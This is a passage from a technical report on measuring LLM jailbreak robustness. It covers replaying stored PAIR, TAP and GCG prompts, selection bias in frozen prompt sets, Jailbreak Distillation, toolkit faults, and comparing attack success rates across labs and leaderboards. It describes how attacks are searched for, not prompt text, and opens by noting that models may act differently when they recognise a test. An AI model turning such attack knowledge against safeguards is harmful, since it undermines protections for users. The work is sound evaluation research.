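These findings all concern cheating and other agent behaviour. We can still only guess how much recognising a test changes a jailbreak score. A lab could measure this by running its prompts on both releases with and without a line that mentions a benchmark, as in the Fable experiment. If the line changes the gap between the releases' scores, the original gap partly reflects how they react to tests.

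### Replaying JailbreakBench's stored prompts

*JailbreakBench* stores each attack's adversarial prompts with the target's responses, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of calls to the target. For instance, one record of PAIR attacking Vicuna-13B lists 30 calls and a success on the fifth. The archive also holds GCG's prompts and human-written templates from JailbreakChat, a website that has since gone offline. Without a copy of those templates, another team could not repeat a test that used them.

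A lab can save the prompts that an adaptive attack generated against one model and send the identical text to any later model. The attack on the later model is then a transferred one, because the prompts were fitted to a different model. *JailbreakBench* notes, when discussing added defences, that transferred attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and the same reasoning applies to a new release.

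If a PAIR search succeeded on 48% of requests to the old model, and its stored prompts succeeded on 10% when replayed on the new one, a new search on the new model might reach 15% or 60%. TAP's new search on Claude 3 Opus, for example, did far better than its replayed prompts.

Replay is more precise than two separate searches, because the lab can compare the releases prompt by prompt. Imagine 300 stored prompts with these results:

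| | Succeeds on new model | Fails on new model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on old model | 80 | 40 |
| Fails on old model | 10 | 170 |

The ASR falls from 40% to 30%. Only the 50 prompts with different outcomes affect the change. If b prompts succeed only on the old model and c only on the new one, the change is (b − c)/n and its standard deviation is roughly

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

With b = 40, c = 10 and n = 300, this gives a standard error of 2.3 points. If each model were tested on its own independent set of 300 prompts and the scores were the same, the standard error would be 3.9 points. The table also shows that ten prompts work only on the new model, which the overall fall of ten points does not show. Some of these ten results may be due to chance, so the lab should run those prompts several more times on both models.

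A new release can also have a lower ASR because it refuses more requests of all kinds. *JailbreakBench* pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with one about businesses convicted or accused of misusing donations. If the new release also refuses many more of the harmless requests, part of its lower ASR comes from refusing more in general.

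### When the lab keeps only the prompts that worked

The way a lab builds its frozen prompt set can make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the lab has 1,000 candidate prompts, each with a 30% chance of success on the old model. It tries each prompt once and keeps only the ones that succeed, about 300. The old model's recorded attack success rate (ASR) on this set is therefore 100%.

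Suppose a lab tries 1,000 adversarial prompts on a model and keeps the 300 that succeed as a fixed test set. If all 1,000 prompts had the same 30% chance of succeeding, only about 90 of the 300 will succeed when the lab reruns them on the same model. A new model that is equally vulnerable will also score about 30%. It will look 70 points safer than the old model if the lab compares that score with the old model's original 100% instead of retesting the old model.

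Real prompts differ in strength, so the ones a lab keeps will usually be better than average. Write pᵢ for the chance that prompt i succeeds on the old model. The lab keeps the prompt with probability pᵢ, and a kept prompt succeeds on replay with probability pᵢ again. The expected score on replay is therefore about

Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ.

When every pᵢ is 0.3, the old model's score on replay is 30%. Now suppose that 500 of the prompts have a 50% chance of succeeding and the other 500 have a 10% chance. The lab still keeps about 300 prompts, but 250 of them come from the stronger half, so the old model's score on replay is 43%.

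Retesting the old model removes the luck, but there is a second error that it leaves in place. The lab has chosen prompts that suit the old model's particular weaknesses. If qᵢ is the chance that prompt i succeeds on the new model, the new model's expected score is

Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

Suppose the new model would also fail on 30% of the full 1,000 prompts, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the old model's. It then fails on 30% of the kept set, 13 points below the old model's retest score, although both models are equally vulnerable to the full list. In the extreme case, 300 prompts always work on the old model and the other 700 never do. The old model then fails on all 300 when retested, and the false gap is still 70 points.

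For PAIR's stored prompts, fit to the old model probably matters more than luck, because Chao and colleagues ran the targets at temperature 0, where responses vary less from run to run.

Prompts collected by attacking the old model can make the new one look safer than it is. A lab can check for this by also attacking the new model and replaying the resulting prompts on the old one. If each model looks weaker on the prompts chosen for it, and by a similar margin, there is little evidence that either is safer. A lab can also collect the prompts by attacking a third model.

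### Jailbreak Distillation

Zhang and colleagues use the second approach. They start with 200 seed requests from *HarmBench* and four small open models, which they call development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. They run four attacks, including TAP, against these models to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. They then count how many development models each prompt breaks and use these counts to select a smaller set, which they give unchanged to every model under test.

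They compare four ways of choosing prompts. The first chooses at random. The second takes the prompts that succeed against the most development models, regardless of what the prompts ask for. The third goes through the seed requests in turn, taking the best remaining prompt for each, and repeats until the set is full. The fourth takes one prompt for each request and fills the remaining places with the most successful prompts overall.

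The table gives the results for single-turn prompts on ten models that were not used to build the set. The third column gives the number of model pairs, out of 45, whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

| Prompts | Average ASR | Pairs of models told apart | Seed requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain *HarmBench* requests | 18.4% | 34 | 18.4% |
| DAN templates | 27.4% | 34 | 42.1% |
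| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 | 66.7% |
| Best for each request | 73.3% | 38 | 85.4% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 34 | 81.0% |
| Most successful overall | 81.8% | 32 | 66.9% |

The selection error would affect scores on the four development models, which were used to choose the prompts, but it does not affect the 81.8%, which comes from held-out models. The held-out models include newer and larger relatives of the development models, which might share their weaknesses, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of significant bias.

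For comparing releases, choosing the most successful prompt for each seed request seems a better compromise than choosing the most successful prompts overall. It distinguished almost as many pairs of models as random choice and found weaknesses on far more requests. Choosing the most successful prompts overall raised the average ASR by almost 29 points over random choice, but those prompts succeeded on practically the same share of requests. More of them targeted requests that were already easy to get through, and 22.5% of the requests were left out. This set also distinguished seven fewer pairs of models than random choice, probably because many scores were close to the maximum.

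The method's main advantage is that a lab can rebuild the set with new attacks, new development models or a different random seed. The compute-intensive searches run only during construction, and each model under test then needs only one response per prompt. However, a rebuilt set may be easier or harder than the last one. Changing only the selection rule moved the average from 53.1% to 81.8%, so a 20-point fall between two editions is, by itself, weak evidence of a change in the model. To compare releases, the lab has to run the new edition on the old release too, which takes little compute because the prompts already exist.

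### Improvement or only a regression check

A regression check tests whether a new release has lost protection that the old one had. A claim of improvement is broader because it also covers attacks the developer has not seen. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI makes a related distinction between how robust safeguards are and how models compare under equivalent conditions. Replaying old prompts can provide equivalent conditions without revealing much about robustness to new attacks.

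Old public prompts are well suited to regression checks. Familiarity should make them easier to refuse, so if a prompt that the old model reliably resisted now works on the new one, the prompt's age can't explain the result. The lab needs to include prompts that the old model resisted, because a set made only of prompts that worked on it can't show a regression.

MLCommons keeps its attack strings secret because this removes one route into training data. But every test of a hosted model sends the prompts to the company that runs it, which may also be the developer. A private set that a lab has used on several releases is still safer than a public one, though the lab can't assume that the developer has never seen it.

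A reserved set protects better against developers adapting to the prompts, because the lab doesn't run it on any model until it is needed. If the lab splits its prompts at random into a regular half and a reserved half, the halves should be about equally difficult. Suppose a new release scores 12% on 150 regular prompts and 26% on 150 reserved ones. The standard deviation of the 14-point gap is about 4.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the developer has probably adapted to the regular half. To measure improvement, the lab runs the reserved half on both releases. With hosted models, it can do this only once, because the prompts no longer count as reserved afterward.

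Scheduled refreshes spread that cost over time. In each edition, the lab keeps some prompts from the last one and replaces the others. Suppose an edition has 100 shared prompts and 200 new ones, with these results:

| | Old release | New release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 shared prompts | 42% | 18% | −24 points |
| 200 new prompts | 46% | 36% | −10 points |

The shared prompts link the two editions even if the lab can no longer run the old release on the other 200. However, the developer has had the longest time to learn them. The new prompts give a better estimate of general improvement, and the lab must run the old release on them as well to get it. With so few prompts, the 14-point difference between the two estimates could still be chance, so it does not prove that the shared prompts have become less reliable.

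Finding material to refresh a benchmark has become easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* took an average of 28.2 minutes to turn a published attack into working code, and it ran the same 30 attacks on models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 with one judge. Testing old and new models together avoids comparing scores from different years. The attacks may still be familiar to the developers of the newer models, who could have read the papers describing them.

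| Prompts | What a lower score on the new release supports |
|---|---|
| Old public set | No loss of protection against known prompts |
| Private set used on earlier releases | The same, with weak evidence of improvement |
| Reserved set, run on both releases | Improvement against the kinds of attack in the set |
| Refreshed set, with only the shared prompts run on both | Mainly a regression check |
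| Refreshed or rebuilt set, with new prompts run on both | Improvement against those new attacks |

The stronger claims in the table also assume that the lab did not use either release to select the prompts. Even then, they apply only to fixed prompts. To claim improvement against an attacker that adapts, the lab has to run a new search for prompts on each release, with the same attacker model and attempt budget.

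Retesting an old release may not reproduce its launch score, because the developer may have changed the model since then. OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the launch figures. Suppose the old model failed on 40% of prompts at launch and fails on 25% after updates, while the new one fails on 20% of the same prompts. The new model's failure rate is 20 points lower than the old one's at launch, but only five points lower than that of the version users had just before the switch. A lab that reports either difference should name the version of the old model it tested and the date of the test.

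## Comparing scores between labs

Labs that report scores for the same attack often use different targets, seed requests, judges and attempt budgets, so their results can be far apart. For example, the reported attack success rate for PAIR is 17% in one paper and 96% in another.

### Two scores for PAIR

The 96% comes from Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), the study that had a judge score each result ten times. This score uses the usual rule, where one harmful verdict is enough, and seems to be based on just ten prompts with five random seeds each.

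The paper doesn't say which of its five open targets the 96% is for. It lists target and judge models but no attacker model, and it lists an attempt budget for Best-of-N but not for PAIR.

Young credits the 17% to Zhou and Arel, uses it to show that Tempest outperforms older attacks, and says that it applies to "comparable models". But Zhou and Arel's comparison of single-turn attacks lists PAIR at 60% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33% on GPT-4 Turbo. They took the 33% from *HarmBench*, which used different requests. The 17% is given without a target, judge or budget, so readers can't work out why it is 79 points below the 96%.

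Other PAIR scores come with more detail:

| Source | Target | Seed requests | Judge | PAIR's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | *JailbreakBench* | Llama Guard | 88% |
| Chao and colleagues | Claude 2.1 | *JailbreakBench* | Llama Guard | 0% |
| Chao and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | *JailbreakBench* | Llama Guard | 48% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AdvBench | GPT-4 | 44% |
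| *HarmBench*, quoted by Zhou and Arel | GPT-4 Turbo | *HarmBench* | – | 33% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 | AdvBench | GPT-4 | 60% |
| Published score listed in *Jailbreak Foundry* | GPT-4 | AdvBench | GPT-4 | 62% |
| Rebuilt attack in *Jailbreak Foundry* | GPT-4 | AdvBench | GPT-4 | 64% |

Attack success rate (ASR) can vary widely with the target model alone. Chao and colleagues kept the attacker, requests, judge and budget the same, and PAIR's ASR ranged from 0% to 88% across target models. The choice of judge can matter almost as much. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, PAIR's ASR was 88% when measured by checking for refusal phrases and 8% when measured by the Qwen judge.

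The number of attempts allowed per request also differs, and allowing more tends to raise the score. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 9, Mehrotra and colleagues apparently allowed 60, and Chao and colleagues allowed 90.

When the target is the same, the scores are much closer. The three for GPT-4 Turbo are within 15 points, even though the requests differed and the model versions may have differed too. In the last three rows the target, the source of the requests and the judge all match, and the scores are 60%, 62% and 64%. Some of that agreement is luck, because a score based on 50 requests has a standard deviation of up to seven points. The 64% also comes from an attempt to match the 62%, so it is not independent. Even so, using the same target, source of requests and judge seems to remove most of the disagreement between PAIR scores.

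### How far shared code helps

Labs can also share the code for an attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 attacks as modules in a common framework and compared each score with the published one. The rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher on average, but individual results ranged from 16 points below the published score to 20 points above it.

The small average shows that the rebuilt attacks had no strong overall tendency to score too high or too low. It reveals little about any single attack, because gaps of +20 and −16 almost cancel out. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, is a better guide to how far off one score is likely to be. The paper gives it as 5.7 points, but the printed gaps for three attacks don't match the scores beside them, and recalculating from the scores gives 5.9.

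The paper also sorts the attacks by how they search for a prompt, so the gaps can be averaged for each kind:

| How the attack searches | Attacks | Mean gap | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one prompt | 16 | +0.9 | 6.0 |
| Tries several prompts and keeps the best | 5 | +1.5 | 4.1 |
| Revises prompts without the target's responses | 3 | −2.4 | 11.8 |
| Revises prompts using the target's responses | 6 | −1.3 | 4.2 |
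| All | 30 | +0.3 | 5.9 |

PAIR and TAP are in the fourth group. This group's gaps were slightly smaller than those of the single-prompt attacks, even though PAIR's and TAP's prompts change from run to run. With only six attacks in the group, the difference could easily be chance. Three of the single-prompt attacks also account for more than half of the single-prompt group's total gap. The data therefore provide no evidence that feedback makes a published score harder to match, at least when the target and judge stay the same.

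The average gap also depends on a one-sided correction. The system tried to repair rebuilt attacks that scored more than ten points too low, but not those that scored too high. The repairs narrowed the average gap of six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without the repairs, the average gap over all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points.

Having the original code mostly prevents scores that are too low. The system had official code for 22 of the attacks and only the paper's text for the other eight. Six of those eight scored below the published figure. On average, the eight scored 4.5 points below the published figures, while the 22 scored 2.0 points above. This makes sense, because a detail missing from a paper is more likely to break an attack than to improve it.

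A more direct test rebuilt five attacks with and without their code. The average ASR was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%. The code added 48.6 points for GTA, which adapts over several turns, but only 5.2 for ABJ, which also adapts to the target's responses. The paper attributes the difference to how much an attack relies on supporting machinery, such as retries and strict output formats. A lab that rebuilds a complicated attack from its description could therefore make a target look far more resistant than it is.

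Differences in code can also raise a score above the published one. The largest increase, 20 points, was for SATA-MLM, an attack that hides key words in the request and has the target fill them in. The rebuilt version retried more persistently and produced fewer invalid prompts, so its higher score arguably reflects a better attack rather than a more vulnerable target.

Even with identical code, two labs can rank the same models in opposite orders if they choose different attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* ran all 30 on ten models, with the same request collection and judge. The average scores for two of the models were:

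| Kind of attack | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Revises prompts using the target's responses | 71.5% | 26.8% |
| Tries several prompts and keeps the best | 45.0% | 50.9% |

A lab that used only the first kind would report that GPT-5.1 was far safer than GPT-4, while one that used only the second would report that GPT-5.1 was slightly less safe.

### Faults in the code itself

A mistake in shared code affects every lab that uses the code. *AdversariaLLM* found several such mistakes in existing toolkits, in addition to the batching problem that changed Llama 3.1 8B's responses.

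A tokenization problem affects attacks such as GCG, which search directly over tokens instead of writing ordinary text. A real user can only send text, which the model's software divides into tokens. Some token sequences can never result from this, because the software merges characters where two pieces of text meet. Older toolkits checked the string an attack adds separately from the rest of the conversation, so they missed merges at its edges.

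*AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than the older check. The problem affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were impossible. An attack that works only as one of these sequences would fail on any service that takes its input as text.

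Other toolkits format conversations incorrectly. They may use the wrong end-of-turn marker, misplace a space or cut long inputs at the wrong point, so the target receives a conversation unlike those in its training data. Correcting these faults and the token check raised GCG's attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm.

Prompts from fixed templates and attacker models are ordinary text, so the token check doesn't affect them. But the formatting faults can affect any prompt a lab sends to an open model running on its own machines. A company that hosts a model normally handles the formatting itself. So when a lab compares an open model with a hosted one, part of the difference it measures could come from the lab's own software.

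*AdversariaLLM* also records the effort used to find a prompt separately from the effort used to sample responses to it, which helps labs compare different kinds of attack. Best-of-N uses little effort on each prompt and samples many responses, while GCG uses much more effort on each prompt and samples few, so a single count of attempts would not compare them fairly. The toolkit's companion package, JudgeZoo, includes 13 judges from earlier papers and warns users when their settings differ from the originals.

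### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish their own safety scores in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. These scores are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls these choices narrow and idiosyncratic. It cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers and testers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024.

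Some outside evaluations were no clearer. According to Kaiyom and colleagues, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published results for five models without naming them. Such results can show that safeguards are weak in general, but a buyer can't use them to choose a model.

Scores from a developer's own attacker, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, are also hard to compare between labs. GPT-Red's scores are informative about the models OpenAI tests with it, but a rival can't score its own model on the same scale unless OpenAI runs the test or shares the attacker.

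Scores from testing before release may also describe an earlier version of the model than the one released. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK institute tested an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. External testers gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which the company then compared with its own results for both the snapshots and the final version. A developer may improve the safeguards after the snapshot, so scores for the snapshot and the finished product can differ even when both are correct.

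According to the same record, Anthropic gives external testers access under settings that prevent it from storing their prompts. This makes it safer to test a hosted model with private prompts, although testers must still trust the company to apply the settings.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. This allows a more direct comparison than separate system cards do, because both companies' models take the same tests. To let the tests run, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results describe the models more than the products customers use.

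The company that wrote a test may have an advantage on it, because it may have trained its models on similar prompts. Running each company's tests on both companies' models helps to detect this. If each company's models do better on its own tests than on the other's, familiarity with the prompts may explain the advantage, and neither company's ranking is reliable by itself.

### Outside testers: one instrument, many models

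An independent tester can give every company's models the same test, which removes many of the differences between system cards. But testers still disagree about what to measure, so scores from different testers are rarely comparable.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. Franco (2026) found that automated attacks broke it on up to 6.1% of requests, compared with 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 under the strongest attack, a tree search. The two results for Fable 5 are compatible because FAR.AI tested whether one fixed attack could work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, while Franco's search could write a different prompt for each request and needed only one of them to work.

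Franco found that fixed obfuscations, which disguise the text of a request, had almost no effect on either model. A tester who used only these obfuscations would have reported success rates near zero for both models and missed the difference between them.

Franco also counts 1,620 harmful responses from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. These totals depend on how many prompts the attacks sent, so they can't be compared with another lab's totals. The percentages are more useful, but only when reported with the number of attempts allowed.

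#### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety results from a company that also runs red-teaming competitions. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, keeps their contents private and gets its attacks from the competitions. For chemical and biological weapons, it tests 54 models with both single prompts and longer conversations and reports the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. The results for three models released in November 2026 were:

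| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A per-attempt success rate is easier to compare between labs than a best-of-K rate because making more attempts doesn't automatically raise it. But it doesn't show whether nearly every attack works occasionally or a few work every time, and attacks that work every time are far more useful to an attacker.

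Outsiders can't rerun the test, as with MLCommons's private prompts. The origin of the attacks may also favour some models. If Gray Swan keeps the attacks that worked in a competition, the models in that competition will tend to look weaker than models that weren't in it, because the attacks were chosen for working on them. A prompt set built using an old release makes a new one look safer for the same reason.

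Scale Labs tried to avoid this problem in a set of human-written prompts. Its red-teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without aiming at a particular model, and the person who selected the final set had written none of them and seen no responses. This probably makes the test weaker, because nobody adjusted those prompts until they worked.

Gray Swan's competitions use a different measure, the share of individual messages that break a safeguard. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A person who first succeeds on the tenth message of a conversation has a rate of 10%, whereas counting by conversation would give 100%.

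Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, made a successful attack. A competition with more experts would probably have a higher attack success rate on the same models. This competition is therefore better for finding new attacks and comparing models within one event than for comparing scores between events.

#### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations with AA-Safety-Adversarial, the firm's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The firm plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions. The index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which should reduce arguments over whether a request was harmful.

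Models also have to answer harmless requests on the same subjects. The final score is a weighted average of the two rates, with refusals of harmful requests counting for more. If those refusals count double, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 80, and so does a model that refuses 75% and answers 90%. But the second model complies with two and a half times as many harmful requests. The adversarial test and the refusal rate are therefore better measures of how a model handles attacks than the overall index.

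Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts or responses. Suppose a closed and an open model each refuse 70% of adversarial prompts without a filter. If the closed model's service adds a filter that stops 80% of the rest, the closed model's total refusal rate rises to 94% (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80), 24 points above the open model's.

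Testing open models without a filter and closed services with one is a reasonable way to estimate what a determined attacker could do, which is the stated aim. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filter, while users of a closed service can't. But the gap between the scores would mislead a company that plans to run the open model behind its own filter, or a researcher who wants to compare how well two developers trained their models to refuse.

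A tester could run the open model with and without a filter, and record whether each refusal from the closed model came from the model itself or from a block by the service. A filter may add little protection, though. When Mehrotra and colleagues added Llama Guard to their targets, TAP succeeded almost as often as it did against the unprotected ones.

### The minimum a score should carry

Monteuuis and colleagues propose that papers reporting an ASR also state the number of harmful verdicts required during the search and during scoring, the judge's temperature during scoring, and confidence intervals. For Best-of-N, they add the judge's temperature during the search. These details matter, but a paper could report all of them for PAIR's 96% ASR and still omit the target, the attacker and the attempt budget.

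They also consider the target's temperature optional because it didn't change how the attacks ranked in their tests. But it changed the ASR by up to 18 points, more than the 15-point spread between the three PAIR scores for GPT-4 Turbo, so a lab needs to know the temperature to compare its score with another lab's.

A reader needs at least these facts to compare two scores:

| | Fixed prompts | Generated prompts |
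|---|---|---|
| Target | Version, test date, temperature, standing instructions, and whether filters were on | The same |
| Seed requests | Name or hash of the list, and the ASR when sent plain | The same |
| Source of the prompts | Hash of the prompt file, and any models used to write or select the prompts | Attack software, attacker model and instructions, with versions, and how often the attacker refused |
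| Attempts | Prompts per request, responses per prompt, and how many successes count | Maximum attempts per request, the stopping rule, and the average number used |
| Judge | Version, success threshold, and error rates on similar responses | The same, and which judge guided the search |
| Uncertainty | Number of requests and of distinct templates | Number of requests, number of complete runs, and the spread between runs |

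Testers can supply almost all of this without publishing a harmful prompt. For example, a hash lets two labs confirm that they used the same private file. Conley and Chang also propose that developers publish both a single-turn and a multi-turn ASR, and flag any model for which the two differ by more than 15 points. This threshold would flag all of the nine Cisco results given earlier except Claude Opus 4.5's. Because it flags almost every model, it is of little use for singling out unusual ones, but it does show how often one score would be misleading without the other.

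If two labs can't match their instruments, they can each test the same open model, with identical weights and settings, and publish that score alongside their own. MLCommons does something similar when it grades models relative to reference models. Suppose the results are:

| | Reference model | Lab's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 50% | 40% |
| Lab B | 30% | 35% |

Lab A's model has a higher ASR than Lab B's, but it did better than the reference model on Lab A's test, while Lab B's model did worse than the reference model on Lab B's test. This suggests that Lab A has the stricter test and possibly the safer model. The evidence is inconclusive because two tests may rank the same models differently, as they did for GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. The labs could check for this by running both tests on a few more reference models and comparing the rankings.
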